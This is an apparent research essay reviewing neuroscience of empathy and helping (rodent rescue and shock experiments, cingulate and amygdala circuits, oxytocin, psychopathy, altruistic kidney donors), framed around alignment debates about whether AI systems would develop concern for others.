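The brain's response to other people's pain can fade too quickly for professional experience to explain. In *Neural Correlates of Empathy with Pain Show Habituation Effects*, Preis, Kröner-Herwig and colleagues (2015) showed 62 people 64 pictures of hands over 128 trials. In half of the pictures, a device was pressing painfully on a finger. Over 45 minutes, the extra response to the painful pictures shrank in the insula and parts of the cingulate, but people's ratings of the pain didn't fall. They were evidently still paying attention, which counts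 against Byrnes's explanation. But the brain responds less to almost anything a person sees repeatedly, and nobody in the scanner could help the people pictured, so the study shows little about whether people stop wanting to help.

### Rats that watch other rats

Animal experiments can control what the observer has experienced. In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, Atsak, Orre and colleagues (2011) gave some female rats four electric shocks to the feet. Two days later, in a different chamber, each rat watched a cage-mate get shocked. The rats that had been shocked themselves froze, while the others showed no significant freezing. Spillover predicts this result, because a rat can't extend the value of a shock to others before it has learned that value for itself.

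Atsak and colleagues propose more specifically that a rat learns to fear squeaks by hearing itself squeak in pain, an explanation similar to Heyes's account of crying babies. Packheiser, Soyman and colleagues (2023), in *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats*, tried to test this. Rats that had felt shocks froze about as much at scrambled squeaks as at real ones, as if the shocks had just made them jumpy. But they made more distress calls when they heard real squeaks, which suggests that they had learned something about the sound. The team then tried to separate pain from squeaking, but stimuli too weak to make a rat squeak were also too weak to produce the effect. They suggest instead temporarily deafening rats during their own shocks.

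The rule that only experienced animals respond has exceptions. Rats and mice that have never felt a shock sometimes freeze if the other animal gets many strong ones. The evidence in people conflicts. Preis and colleagues earlier found weaker insula and cingulate responses in participants who had felt the finger device. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Different Effects of Firsthand Pain and Nonpain Electrical Stimulation*, gave 26 people painful or painless shocks, and those who had felt pain reported more empathy for hands in painful situations.

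The closest thing to a direct test of unlearning is *Repeated Witnessing of Conspecifics in Pain* (Carrillo, Migliorati and colleagues, 2015). Rats that had felt mild shocks watched a familiar rat get five stronger ones in each of six daily sessions. The watchers froze in the first three sessions, during which they saw 15 shocks and received none. From the fourth session onwards, they no longer froze significantly more than before the shocks began. In a pilot experiment, freezing still declined when the researchers spaced out the sessions, changed the surroundings and gave the watchers a reminder shock.

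The watchers kept moving towards the other rat when its shocks began, so they hadn't learned to look away. That fits Millidge's account of fading better than Byrnes's. But the share of watchers that yawned rose from none on the first day to over 70 per cent on each of the last two. A drug that blocks the production of stress hormones reduced the yawning, so the rats may still have been upset after they stopped freezing.

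Freezing is a poor measure of concern. *Similar levels of emotional contagion in male and female rats* suggests that rats use each other's fear as information about danger to themselves. *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* adds that one rat might copy another's freezing without sharing its feeling. If freezing is a response to danger, it should fade once a rat learns that the danger threatens only the other rat, whether or not its concern fades too.

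Pleasure is a cleaner comparison with Ahmed's tofu. *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* (Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch, 2022) describes an experiment in which rats watched another rat receive sugar pellets. At first the watchers made the high-pitched calls that rats make when something good happens. Within a few trials they switched to distress calls, and dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, followed the same pattern. This is the best evidence that learning can remove spillover quickly. But an error signal should only have reduced the value to zero, so something else must have made the other rat's good fortune unpleasant, perhaps envy or disappointment at getting nothing.

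Learning to tell their own shocks from another rat's left rats less concerned for the other rat than for themselves, but it didn't remove their concern. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, lights showed which rat was about to be shocked. Rats mostly learned the difference, and froze more at the signal for their own shock than at the signal for the other rat's. Their dopamine rose after the other rat's shock, possibly out of relief. In another task from the same laboratory, rats were slower and less likely to press a lever for sugar if pressing it would also shock their neighbour. Different sounds signalled their own shocks and their neighbour's, so confusing the two probably wasn't why they held back.

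### An experiment to separate the accounts

With a few changes, the lever task could test all these ideas. Only half the rats would have felt shocks before. Signals would show which rat was in danger, and the neighbour's shocks would never predict the observer's own. The rats would make hundreds of choices between taking the sugar and sparing the neighbour. Finally, researchers would silence the circuit they suspected of supplying a social reward and have the rats continue choosing.

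| Account | Early choices | After hundreds of trials | After silencing the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover alone | Experienced rats spare their neighbour | They stop | No further change |
| Spillover kept up by a real reward or penalty | Experienced rats spare their neighbour | They continue | They gradually stop |
| Others' welfare predicts one's own | Rats spare their neighbour out of habit | They stop, since the link is gone | No further change |
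| An inborn dislike of squeaks | Both groups spare their neighbour | Both continue | Both stop if the circuit handles squeaks |

Spillover alone and a habit of mutual dependence make similar predictions in the later stages. To separate them, researchers could raise some of the rats so that a companion's welfare had never affected their own, and could also record dopamine. Under spillover alone, an unexpected shock to the neighbour should at first produce a positive prediction error, because the observer expects something bad that never comes. That error should then shrink to nothing. If a real penalty follows, an unexpected shock should keep producing a negative error however often it happens.

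These results could rule out spillover as the whole explanation, but they wouldn't decide between Byrnes's mechanism and Millidge's amended one, since both include a real reward. To tell them apart, researchers would have to disable the gate that, in Byrnes's mechanism, switches learning off while a rat attends to its neighbour. With learning left on, Byrnes's read-out of the neighbour's feelings should decay, while Millidge's version has no such gate to disable. Nobody can run this test yet, because nobody has found the gate.

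## Which brain circuits cause helping

Nobody has run the whole lever experiment, but researchers have run parts of it by switching brain areas off and on in rats and mice to see whether the animals help less or more. Brain scans can't show whether an area causes helping, because the area may be active whenever someone helps without contributing to the decision.

Most of these experiments use one of three methods. Muscimol is a drug that silences neurons near the injection site for a few hours. In chemogenetics, a virus gives neurons an artificial receptor, so that a drug with little other effect can quieten or excite them. Optogenetics uses a light-sensitive protein instead and works within milliseconds.

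### Rats that watch shocks and rats that cause them

In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) recorded from cells in that brain region while rats watched another rat get shocks. They also heated the watcher's own paws or tail with a laser and played it a tone it had learned to fear. Of the 59 cells that responded to the other rat's shocks, 28 also responded to the painful laser, when chance alone would produce about three. Only three of those 28 also responded to the tone, so the rest weren't reacting to just anything alarming.

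The team trained a program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the firing of these and other cells. Without further training, it could also estimate the strength of the laser, with a correlation of 0.66. A program trained on the laser failed to estimate the other rat's shocks, with a correlation of 0.13, unless the team restricted it to cells that responded to both. Many cells that carry clear information about a rat's own pain therefore seem to carry little about another rat's.

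Muscimol in the same area made rats freeze much less when they watched another rat being shocked, but they froze just as much at the tone. The cingulate therefore matters for catching another rat's distress and not for fear in general. As Carrillo and colleagues point out, a rat could catch distress without understanding that it belongs to another rat.

The same laboratory then tested what rats would give up. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, let 24 rats choose between two levers that each delivered one sugar pellet. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, pressing that lever also gave a one-second shock to the rat next door. To measure the change, the team calculated:

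switching = (b − s) ÷ (b + s)

Here b is how often the rat chose that lever before the shocks began, and s is how often it chose it afterwards. A rat that went from 80 per cent to 40 per cent would score 0.33. Nine of the 24 rats switched significantly, compared with one of 14 when neither lever gave shocks and none of eight when the neighbour's shocks came at random, regardless of which lever the rat pressed.

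The rats would give up only a limited amount of food to avoid the harmful lever. Three of seven switched to the safe lever when it delivered one pellet and the harmful one delivered two, but none of 11 switched when the harmful one delivered three. Rats also didn't switch if they had already practised for several hundred extra trials, possibly because pressing the lever had become a habit.

Rats whose cingulate was silenced with muscimol kept pressing the lever that harmed their neighbour, while rats injected with salt water switched away from it. The rats given muscimol still seemed able to switch levers for extra food, although only 13 animals took that test. Because the drug was active throughout, it might have stopped the rats from noticing their neighbour's distress, from minding it or from connecting it with the lever.

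Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues don't call the rats altruistic. A rat might change levers because it finds its neighbour's reactions unpleasant, just as rats change levers to avoid a loud noise or a bright light, or because it fears for its own safety. Results also vary between laboratories. *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a 2025 review, describes a later version in which one lever delivered food and shocked the neighbour, while the other did neither. Females tended to give more shocks than males, whereas the original experiment found no sex difference.

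### Pain that spreads between mice

Monique Smith discovered by accident that mice can pick up sensitivity to pain from each other. As a graduate student, she was studying alcohol withdrawal, which makes mice more sensitive to pain, and noticed that her water-drinking control mice had become oversensitive too. *I Feel Your Pain* (Sukel, 2021) describes the experiments that Smith and Robert Malenka then ran at Stanford. They injected an irritant into one paw of a mouse and left an uninjured mouse with it for an hour. The uninjured mouse became oversensitive in both hind paws for about four hours.

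Smith and Malenka used light to silence the connections from the anterior cingulate to the nucleus accumbens during that hour. The bystander then picked up less of the injured mouse's sensitivity to pain, while the injured mouse was as sore as before. Stimulating the same connections made the bystander's sensitivity last for days. Mice in pain became less sensitive after spending time with a mouse that had received morphine, and this relief also seemed to depend on the connections to the accumbens.

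Silencing the connections to the accumbens didn't stop mice from learning fear by watching another mouse get shocked. This learning depended instead on the connections from the cingulate to the basolateral amygdala.

The route may influence what an animal does next. The 2024 meta-analysis *Social contagion of pain and fear results in opposite social behaviors* found that rodents that catch another's pain tend to approach and groom that animal more, while those that catch its fear tend to do so less. Smith's experiments didn't test this, since they measured how sore the bystander's paws were and not whether it helped the injured mouse.

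### Licking someone else's wound

Mice help injured companions without training. In *Cortical regulation of helping behaviour towards others in pain*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) injected melittin, the main component of bee venom, into one hind paw of a mouse. Its cagemate groomed it more than usual and also licked the injured paw, but not the others. Cagemates of stressed but uninjured mice also groomed them more than usual, but did not lick their paws more.

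The licking seems to help. Injured mice that received a lot of attention spent less time licking themselves, and they rarely pulled away. The helper was the one that stopped in 88 per cent of cases.

Silencing the cingulate reduced both the licking and the grooming, although the mice investigated their cagemates as much as before and still preferred company. Stimulating it increased both, and the extra licking went only to the injured paw. Stimulating the neighbouring prelimbic cortex had no effect. When a mouse was itself in pain, stimulating its cingulate didn't make it lick its own wound more, so the area doesn't simply trigger licking.

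These are the best experiments yet on whether the cingulate causes helping, but they don't show that a *shared* code does. Only 8.7 per cent of the cells that responded to another mouse's pain also responded to the mouse's own, compared with 47 per cent in Carrillo's rats, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the experiments differed in species, recording method and type of pain. Across the whole population of cells, a program trained to recognise the mouse's own pain could also recognise another's, and vice versa, so the cells' activity carried some information common to both. But Zhang and colleagues silenced cells of every kind, so they would have seen the same results if only the cells that respond solely to others' pain caused helping.

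Some of the licking may be a response to the wound rather than to suffering. Mice also licked the injured paws of sedated cagemates, which showed no sign of pain, though the mice took longer to find the right paw. A smell or some swelling must have been enough to prompt the licking. Silencing the cingulate reduced this licking too.

### Why a rat frees another rat

In the most famous experiment on helping in rodents, from 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason trapped a rat in a narrow tube inside an arena where its cagemate roamed free. Only the free rat could open the tube. Over several days, most of the free rats learned to open it, but they didn't learn to open tubes that were empty or held a toy. When a second tube contained chocolate, they opened both and usually left some chocolate for the other rat.

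A rat that frees a trapped rat may just want company. Ben-Ami Bartal's team found that rats freed the trapped rat even when it was released into a separate area, but Alan Silberberg and other critics replied that a rat may keep doing something that used to bring it company. Experiments with water partly address this objection. *Why help others?*, a 2023 review, describes prairie voles that opened a door to rescue a companion from water but did not open it when the companion was dry. Rats that had been in trouble themselves were also quicker to help.

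The drive for company has its own brain circuits. Fukumitsu, Kaneko and colleagues (2022) traced contact-seeking in female mice to signalling in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus (*Amylin-Calcitonin receptor signaling in the medial preoptic area mediates affiliative social behaviors*). In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues found two connected groups of neurons there. One is active when a mouse is alone and makes it seek others out, and the other becomes active when it has company again. This arrangement resembles the one for hunger and fullness. A lonely mouse that frees another from a trap could therefore be satisfying its own need for company.

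Mice might also free a trapped mouse because the tube holding it interests them. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* (2019) argues that this interest leads them to gnaw through the tube's paper lid, regardless of how they feel about the mouse inside.

Another objection is that the free rat wants to stop the prisoner's distress calls. In *The role of the anterior insula during targeted helping behavior* (2022), Cox, Kearns and colleagues silenced the anterior insula in male rats that had learned to help a distressed companion. The rats helped less, and their companions called more. So the calls alone can't have been enough to make a rat help. But the insula might make the calls unpleasant, in which case silencing it would remove a selfish reason to help along with any kinder one.

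Drugs that reduce anxiety also make rats less likely to help. This suggests that a rat has to be upset before it will open the door. It doesn't show whether the rat is trying to help its companion or to calm itself, since people who feel concern are often upset too.

### Comfort, parenting and a circuit for care

Much older parts of the brain can also produce caring behaviour. In 2021 Ye Emily Wu, Weizhe Hong and colleagues found cells in the mouse medial amygdala that promote grooming of stressed companions. These cells act through their connections to the preoptic area, which is better known for its role in parenting. In 2014 Dulac's laboratory reported that killing the preoptic cells that contain the signalling molecule galanin disrupted mice's care of their pups. Stimulating the same cells in virgin males, which often attack pups, made them groom the pups instead.

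Comforting adults and caring for the young both involve the preoptic area. This shared location fits de Waal's suggestion that comforting adults evolved from caring for the young, but it is weak evidence, because that area also contains cells for sleep, temperature and mating.

*Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for care in more detail. The researchers injected melittin into the back of a mouse's neck, where it couldn't lick itself, and its cagemate groomed it and licked the spot. The circuit starts in the hypothalamus, where some neurons release vasopressin, a hormone closely related to oxytocin. The vasopressin excites cells in the central amygdala, which connect to a part of the brainstem rich in dopamine neurons.

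Mice without these amygdala cells were slower to care for a cagemate in pain and did less for it. They also lost the usual preference for being near it, although they were as sociable as other mice in ordinary tests. When the team stimulated the cells with light, mice immediately began to groom their cagemates, even healthy ones, but they licked the injection site only if the cagemate was in pain.

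The stimulation also made mice that were alone make licking movements, so these cells may partly control the movement. But they must do more than that, because mice without them groomed themselves normally but no longer sought out the sufferer. The last connection, to the dopamine area, seems to make caring rewarding. This is close to the real reward that Byrnes's proposed circuit needs, one that depends on how someone else is doing.

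The mice may also have been helping to relieve their own stress. Those that could see, hear and smell the injured cagemate through a divider, but not touch it, had more stress hormone in their blood than those that could groom it. A drug that blocks the stress response reduced their care. Geng and colleagues interpret caring as a way for both animals to calm down.

### Pulling an unconscious companion's tongue

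In early 2025 three research teams reported that mice tend unconscious companions. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice repeatedly used their teeth to pull an anaesthetised cagemate's tongue out of its mouth. The cagemate got back on its feet sooner than anaesthetised mice left alone. Pinching the tongue with an instrument had a similar effect, but pinching the back or a hind paw didn't. Silencing a pathway from the thalamus to the nucleus accumbens made bystanders pull the tongue less, and activating it made them pull it more.

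This behavior may only look like first aid. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse’s intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, points to a flaw in one of the other experiments. The unconscious and dead mice, which got similar attention, were lying on their backs, which is rare for a mouse. The sleeping mice lay on their bellies and got little. A mouse may simply groom any open mouth it can reach. In Cao's experiment the bystanders didn't groom dead mice this way, so the teams disagree even about what triggers the behavior.

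The third team, again Hong's laboratory, found that the medial amygdala drives this attention to the face, and that its activity is different when a mouse comforts a stressed companion. Mice seem to have several responses to companions in trouble, each suited to a different kind of trouble. These responses could have evolved without mice having any idea that they were saving a life.

### Oxytocin

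Churchland gives oxytocin a large part in the origins of morality. The best evidence that it contributes to comforting comes from prairie voles, which form lasting pairs. In 2016 James Burkett, Larry Young and colleagues found that voles groom a partner more after it has been through something stressful. A drug that blocks oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate stopped this extra grooming.

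In Geng's experiments, mice that could not make oxytocin cared for cagemates in pain as much as other mice did, but mice that lacked one of the vasopressin receptors cared for them less. Injecting mice with oxytocin also made no difference to how quickly they freed a cagemate from a tube over ten days of testing.

Textbooks long attributed pair bonding in voles to oxytocin. But in 2023 Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues bred prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, and the voles still formed pair bonds and nursed their young. A brain that has never had the receptor may develop another way to do the same job, or the drugs used to block oxytocin receptors in earlier experiments may also have blocked vasopressin receptors, which are similar. In either case, a designer couldn't reproduce attachment by copying oxytocin alone.

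### Damaged and disrupted human brains

Nobody can inject muscimol into a healthy volunteer's brain, so the human evidence comes from brain damage, magnetic pulses and sham painkillers.

European Scientist reports on a study from the universities of Birmingham and Oxford that gives the ventromedial prefrontal cortex a critical role in helping that takes effort. Patricia Lockwood and colleagues, whose study appeared in 2024, compared 25 people with damage to this area, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 with no damage. Participants could either rest or squeeze a handle to earn rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. Researchers often describe such choices with a simple formula:

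value = R − k·E²

The value of squeezing is R − kE², where R is the reward, E is the effort, and k measures how much effort puts a person off. If R is 10 and E is 4, someone with a k of 0.5 gets a value of 2 and squeezes, while someone with a k of 0.7 gets −1.2 and rests. Most people have a higher k when someone else gets the reward. People with ventromedial damage had an even higher k in that case, and they squeezed less hard for the other person. But damage towards the side of the area made people more helpful than patients with damage elsewhere.

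Nobody in this experiment was in pain, so the ventromedial cortex seems to help people decide whether someone else's gain is worth the effort, which is different from sharing a feeling.

Damage to the basolateral amygdala has had mixed effects. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, can destroy this area while leaving most of the brain intact. In 2013 Jack van Honk and colleagues found that three people with such damage entrusted strangers with far more money than other people did. In 2025 Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues reported that people with such damage were about as generous as others to those close to them, but less generous to strangers. Trusting someone with an investment differs from giving money away, and both groups were tiny. The area may help people adjust their generosity to the situation without being a source of it.

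In 2018 Selene Gallo and colleagues ran the experiment on touch areas that Bonini and colleagues cited. Neuroscience News' *The Neuroscience of Prosocial Behavior* presents it as a test of whether changing activity in those areas changes people's willingness to help. Participants saw a woman get hurt and could give up money to reduce her pain. They normally gave more when she seemed to be in more pain. Magnetic pulses over the somatosensory cortex weakened this link when participants saw only her hand react, but not when they saw her face. In a related test, disrupting the area with a weak electric current made people worse at judging how much pain a hand was in. So the area seems to contribute to helping by letting people judge how bad someone's pain is.

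The most direct human evidence that a person's own pain system affects helping comes from giving people sham painkillers. In an experiment published in 2022, Helena Hartmann, Claus Lamm and colleagues gave 45 people a placebo painkiller and compared them with 45 others. Participants could squeeze a handle to reduce the shocks that another person would receive. The placebo group squeezed less hard, and they chose to help less often when helping was easiest. People who found the other person's pain more unpleasant helped more.

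The effect on choices appeared only at the lowest level of effort, though, and the placebo didn't clearly reduce empathy across the whole group. As with Rütgen's placebos, people may just have expected the shocks to hurt less. *Endogenous opioid receptor system mediates costly altruism in the human brain* (2024) links the brain's own painkilling system to helping. People with more opioid receptors available had weaker brain responses to another person's pain. This correlation can't show that the receptors change anyone's willingness to help.

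### Shared codes, inborn drives or both

The results fit best with a sequence that starts in the cortex and continues in older parts of the brain. Two cortical areas, the cingulate and insula, would help to register that another animal is in trouble, what is wrong and where it hurts. The older amygdala and hypothalamus would then provide the drive to respond. Stimulating a mouse's cingulate produced extra licking only at the injured paw, as if the signal still depended on finding a problem, but stimulating the central amygdala made mice groom companions that had nothing wrong with them. Smith's results also fit this account, since the cingulate in those mice sent signals about pain and fear to different regions deeper in the brain.

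It is clearer that both areas are involved than which one acts first. Burkett's voles needed oxytocin, which the hypothalamus makes, to act on the cingulate before they would console others, so the hypothalamus also influences the cingulate. The smell of a wound might reach the older circuits without passing through any shared code for pain. Researchers could test the order by stimulating one area while silencing the other and watching whether a mouse cares for an injured cagemate.

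| Arrangement | Stimulate central amygdala, silence cingulate | Stimulate cingulate, silence central amygdala |
|---|---|---|
| Cingulate drives amygdala | Care | No care |
| Amygdala drives cingulate | No care | Care |
| Either is enough | Care | Care |
| Both must be active | No care | No care |

If the first arrangement is right, a mouse with a silent cingulate might groom its cagemate but have trouble finding the wound.

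Even a clear result wouldn't show that the push is inborn, because the mice in these experiments were adults that had grown up with other mice. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (2026) links the comfort a mouse has received to how it later grooms others, so upbringing probably adjusts the circuit. But learning from one's own pain is unlikely to have built the whole circuit, because the route from vasopressin to the dopamine neurons depends on a particular hormone and receptor, and genes specify both.

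## Why people with human brains differ so much in concern for others

An ordinary human brain has both the general-purpose cortex that Millidge's argument relies on and the older structures that Byrnes's relies on. Yet some people with such brains give a kidney to a stranger, and others would kill a stranger for his wallet. It is hard to explain why some people have so little concern for others if the brain's general design is enough to produce it.

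### Measuring psychopathy

People with psychopathy are callous, impulsive and antisocial, with shallow emotions and little sense of guilt. Researchers usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained interviewer, who ideally has also read the person's files, scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2. The usual cut-off is 30 out of 40, though European researchers use 25 (van Dongen, 2020, *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*). Some items describe emotions and dealings with others, such as a lack of remorse, and others describe impulsiveness and crime. Someone could score zero for both lack of empathy and lack of remorse and still reach 30.

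*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies with a total of 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5 per cent of adults have psychopathy. Among studies that used the PCL-R, the estimate was only 1.2 per cent. Van Dongen puts the prevalence in prisons at 20 to 30 per cent. Recent research mostly supports treating psychopathy as an extreme of normal personality rather than a separate category, so its prevalence depends on where researchers set the cutoff. Even at 1.2 per cent, a country with 50 million adults would have 600,000 people with psychopathy.

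### Other people's distress as a punishment

Suppose a four-year-old boy hits his sister to get her toy lorry, and she cries. Blair (2005), in *Responding to the emotions of others*, argues that sad and frightened faces are naturally unpleasant to see, so seeing her face acts as a punishment even if no one has taught the boy that crying is bad. After enough of these episodes, the thought of hitting her becomes unpleasant too. Blair thinks the punishment is too weak to have this effect in people with psychopathy. He attributes this to a problem in the amygdala, which helps people learn what to avoid.

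People with psychopathy sweat less than others in response to sad faces, and in nearly all the studies Blair reviews they have trouble recognising fearful ones. No study he found showed difficulty with angry, happy or surprised faces. Three out of four studies of mentalising, the ability to work out what others think, found no impairment, and the fourth used an unusual measure. This combination of weaker responses to distress and apparently normal mentalising is close to what Byrnes expects of an AI without social drives.

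Upbringing doesn't easily make up for the deficit. Parents who point out a victim's distress to a child tend to have less antisocial children, but Blair cites a study in which this made no significant difference for children with psychopathic tendencies. Pointing out distress gives a child nothing to learn from if the distress doesn't bother him.

Blair's theory also requires a simpler mechanism than Byrnes's or Millidge's. A crying face could work as a signal even if the observer's brain had no shared code for its own pain and other people's, much like the happy squeak that might explain why rats help each other.

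### Whether they can't empathise or don't

In a 2013 experiment in the Netherlands, Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and a control group. Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013) describes its three parts. Participants first watched clips as they would a favourite film. The clips showed one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. Participants then watched the clips again and tried to feel what one of the people felt. Finally, the researchers touched and slapped the participants' hands to find the brain areas that responded when they experienced the touch themselves.

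When the offenders just watched, these areas responded less than in the control group. When the researchers asked them to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. If their brains had been unable to represent other people's feelings this way, asking shouldn't have helped. The offenders seem to have been able to empathise but not inclined to do it unprompted.

Keysers and Valeria Gazzola, another member of the team, developed this distinction in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* (2014). They argue that inclination may better predict whether people help at a cost to themselves. That seems plausible, since people who pass an accident usually have nobody telling them to empathise. The distinction also matters for testing AI. A developer who asked an AI to imagine a user's pain, and found a strong response inside the network, would have measured its ability but learned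 little about what it does when nobody asks.

The result fits poorly with the simplest form of Millidge's theory, in which seeing someone in pain activates the shared code and the learned reward model then responds to it. If the code has to be prompted, something other than overlap must normally prompt it. Byrnes's theory includes two candidates, the social attention reflex and physiological arousal. In his formula, reward = f × a × p, a person whose arousal (a) stayed near zero would get almost no penalty from other people's suffering, however well he recognized it.

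But Meffert's team measured brain activity, not what people felt or did, so *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this interpretation somewhat speculative. The team also studied only 18 offenders, so it could have missed a moderate difference that remained after the instruction.

Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, found something similar in 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Participants looked at unpleasant pictures and either just watched or tried to strengthen or weaken their emotional response. High scorers showed less activity than the others in the left insula when they just watched, but not when they tried to feel more. Mental effort might explain part of this, because trying to feel *less* also raised activity in the insula. But both tasks take effort, and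 high scorers' left insula and amygdala were more active when they tried to feel more than when they tried to feel less.

The best evidence that something is still missing comes from a larger study, *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013). The researchers showed 121 male prisoners pictures of everyday injuries, such as a finger caught in a door, and told them to imagine the injuries happening either to themselves or to someone else. When the 37 men with high psychopathy scores imagined their own pain, their brains responded strongly, and the right anterior insula was even more active than in low scorers. When they imagined someone else's pain, their insula and amygdala responded less than in low scorers. Eye tracking showed that they hadn't simply looked away.

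Different instructions may explain why this result seems to contradict Meffert's. Meffert's participants had to try to feel what the person in the film felt, which they could do by imagining the slap on their own hand. Decety's participants only had to imagine that the injury was happening to someone else, which a person can do without feeling anything. Both results would make sense if people with psychopathy can use their own feelings as a model of someone else's but rarely do so without a reason.

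Decety and colleagues also found more activity in the ventral striatum, a reward-related area that includes the nucleus accumbens, when high scorers imagined other people's pain. They suggest that these men may have enjoyed imagining it, but the evidence is weak. Activity in this area doesn't prove pleasure, and its correlation with the emotional and interpersonal part of the checklist was only 0.21, which means the two shared less than 5 per cent of their variation.

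Other studies conflict on whether psychopathy weakens the brain's response. Nummenmaa et al. (2021) found that psychopathic offenders had stronger responses in the insula and cingulate to scenes of violence. *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy* reports that male students with many psychopathic traits had a stronger touch-related response to others' pain, even though they reported less concern. But *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a review, describes a study of 19 psychopathic offenders whose movement and touch areas responded less than other men's to nearly every emotional expression except crying. These studies showed people different things and tested different groups, but a strong brain response to someone's pain doesn't guarantee concern.

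### A poor learner or a missing drive

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge concludes that psychopaths have generally faulty learned reward models, rather than only lacking empathy. He points out that they also tend to be reckless, poor at controlling their emotions and bad at learning from punishment. If someone's reward model barely learns that their own pain is bad, it has little negative value to extend to other people's pain.

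The rival explanation is that psychopaths learn well enough but have a weak or missing inborn drive towards empathy. One commenter on Millidge's post predicted that evolution had given people such a drive and that an AI without it wouldn't develop human-like concern. If so, psychopathy could result from a human brain lacking that drive.

A small calculation shows how to tell these explanations apart. Suppose that seeing a victim's distress carries a built-in penalty, r, and that each episode moves the expected value of hurting someone, V, towards it:

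change in V = η·(r − V)

Here η is the learning rate, and V starts at zero. We can compare a typical person, for whom r is −1 and η is 0.1, with someone whose penalty is a fifth as large (r is −0.2) and someone who learns a fifth as fast (η is 0.02).

| | V after 10 episodes | V after 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person (r = −1, η = 0.1) | −0.65 | −1.00 |
| Weak drive (r = −0.2, η = 0.1) | −0.13 | −0.20 |
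| Slow learner (r = −1, η = 0.02) | −0.18 | −0.87 |

After 10 episodes, the person with the weak drive and the slow learner look much the same. After 100, the slow learner has nearly caught up, but the person with the weak drive never will. The slow learner should also have trouble learning from punishments that involve nobody else, such as losing money, while the person with the weak drive should learn from those as well as anyone. The calculation leaves out spillover from one's own pain, which Millidge would also expect to be weak in psychopathy.

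Offenders with psychopathy have trouble learning from ordinary punishments. Blair reviews experiments in which they were slow to stop making responses that brought a penalty. When a signal came before something unpleasant, they also developed less fear of it than other people did. This supports Millidge's view. But offenders in their thirties have seen far more than 100 people in distress, so slow learning alone can't explain why they remain callous.

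Some of the learning problem may be a problem of attention. Van Dongen describes a theory that people with psychopathy fail to notice information unrelated to their current goal, which could include a warning or a victim's face. Their weak fear responses depend on where their attention is, which supports this theory. Decety's prisoners also responded strongly when they imagined their own pain, which suggests that they had learned that pain is bad. They had trouble extending this to others, as you would expect if they lacked a social drive, or if Millidge is right that their reward models generalise poorly.

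Both explanations could be partly right, since the PCL-R combines callousness and impulsiveness in one score. Poor learning from punishment may contribute more to the impulsiveness, and a weak response to distress more to the callousness. Van Dongen argues that there are several types of psychopathy with different causes, and if so, no single cause will explain them all.

### How reliable the amygdala findings are

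Blair's and Millidge's accounts both give the amygdala a central role, and some evidence supports them. Blair cites a study in which people with psychopathy had smaller amygdalae. People with amygdala damage also have trouble recognising fear and learning to avoid punishment, much as people with psychopathy do. *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy* compared 11 imprisoned psychopaths with 18 other people on recognising emotions and understanding others' feelings. The psychopaths did about as well overall, but their amygdalae were less active, so they may have been doing the tasks in a different way.

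Studies often don't find this difference, though. Shane and Groat had chosen in advance to examine the amygdala, among other areas, but found no difference there between their groups when people just watched unpleasant pictures. An earlier study that Decety and colleagues mention found a stronger response in psychopathy. In 2022 Philip Deming and colleagues reviewed the MRI research and reported that most analyses of amygdala activity found no significant difference.

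One possible reason is that the amygdala contains several small structures with different jobs, which an ordinary scan can barely separate. *Unzipping empathy in psychopathy* proposes that the problem in psychopathy is in two of them, the basolateral and central parts. In the central amygdala of mice, Geng's team found the cells that make the animals care for a cagemate in pain. Nobody knows whether the equivalent human cells are different in psychopathy.

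### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, has studied people at the other extreme, who underwent major surgery to donate a kidney to a stranger. In 2014 Marsh and colleagues compared 19 of these donors with 20 other people. The donors' right amygdala was about 8 per cent larger on average and responded more to frightened faces, the opposite of what Blair's theory predicts for psychopathy.

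In 2018 Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and colleagues compared brain responses in 25 donors and 27 controls when they received painful pressure and when they watched a stranger receive it. In the anterior insula, the donors' responses to their own pain and the stranger's overlapped more than the controls' did. For Millidge, this is perhaps the most encouraging evidence on shared codes, because it links overlap to a real act of kindness that required sacrifice. But people who already care about strangers probably watch them more closely, which could increase the overlap. The team also compared activity within regions, so the result doesn't show whether the same neurons were involved.

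Donors also differ in how quickly their generosity falls as people become less close to them. Psychologists describe this with a simple formula:

V = v ÷ (1 + k·N)

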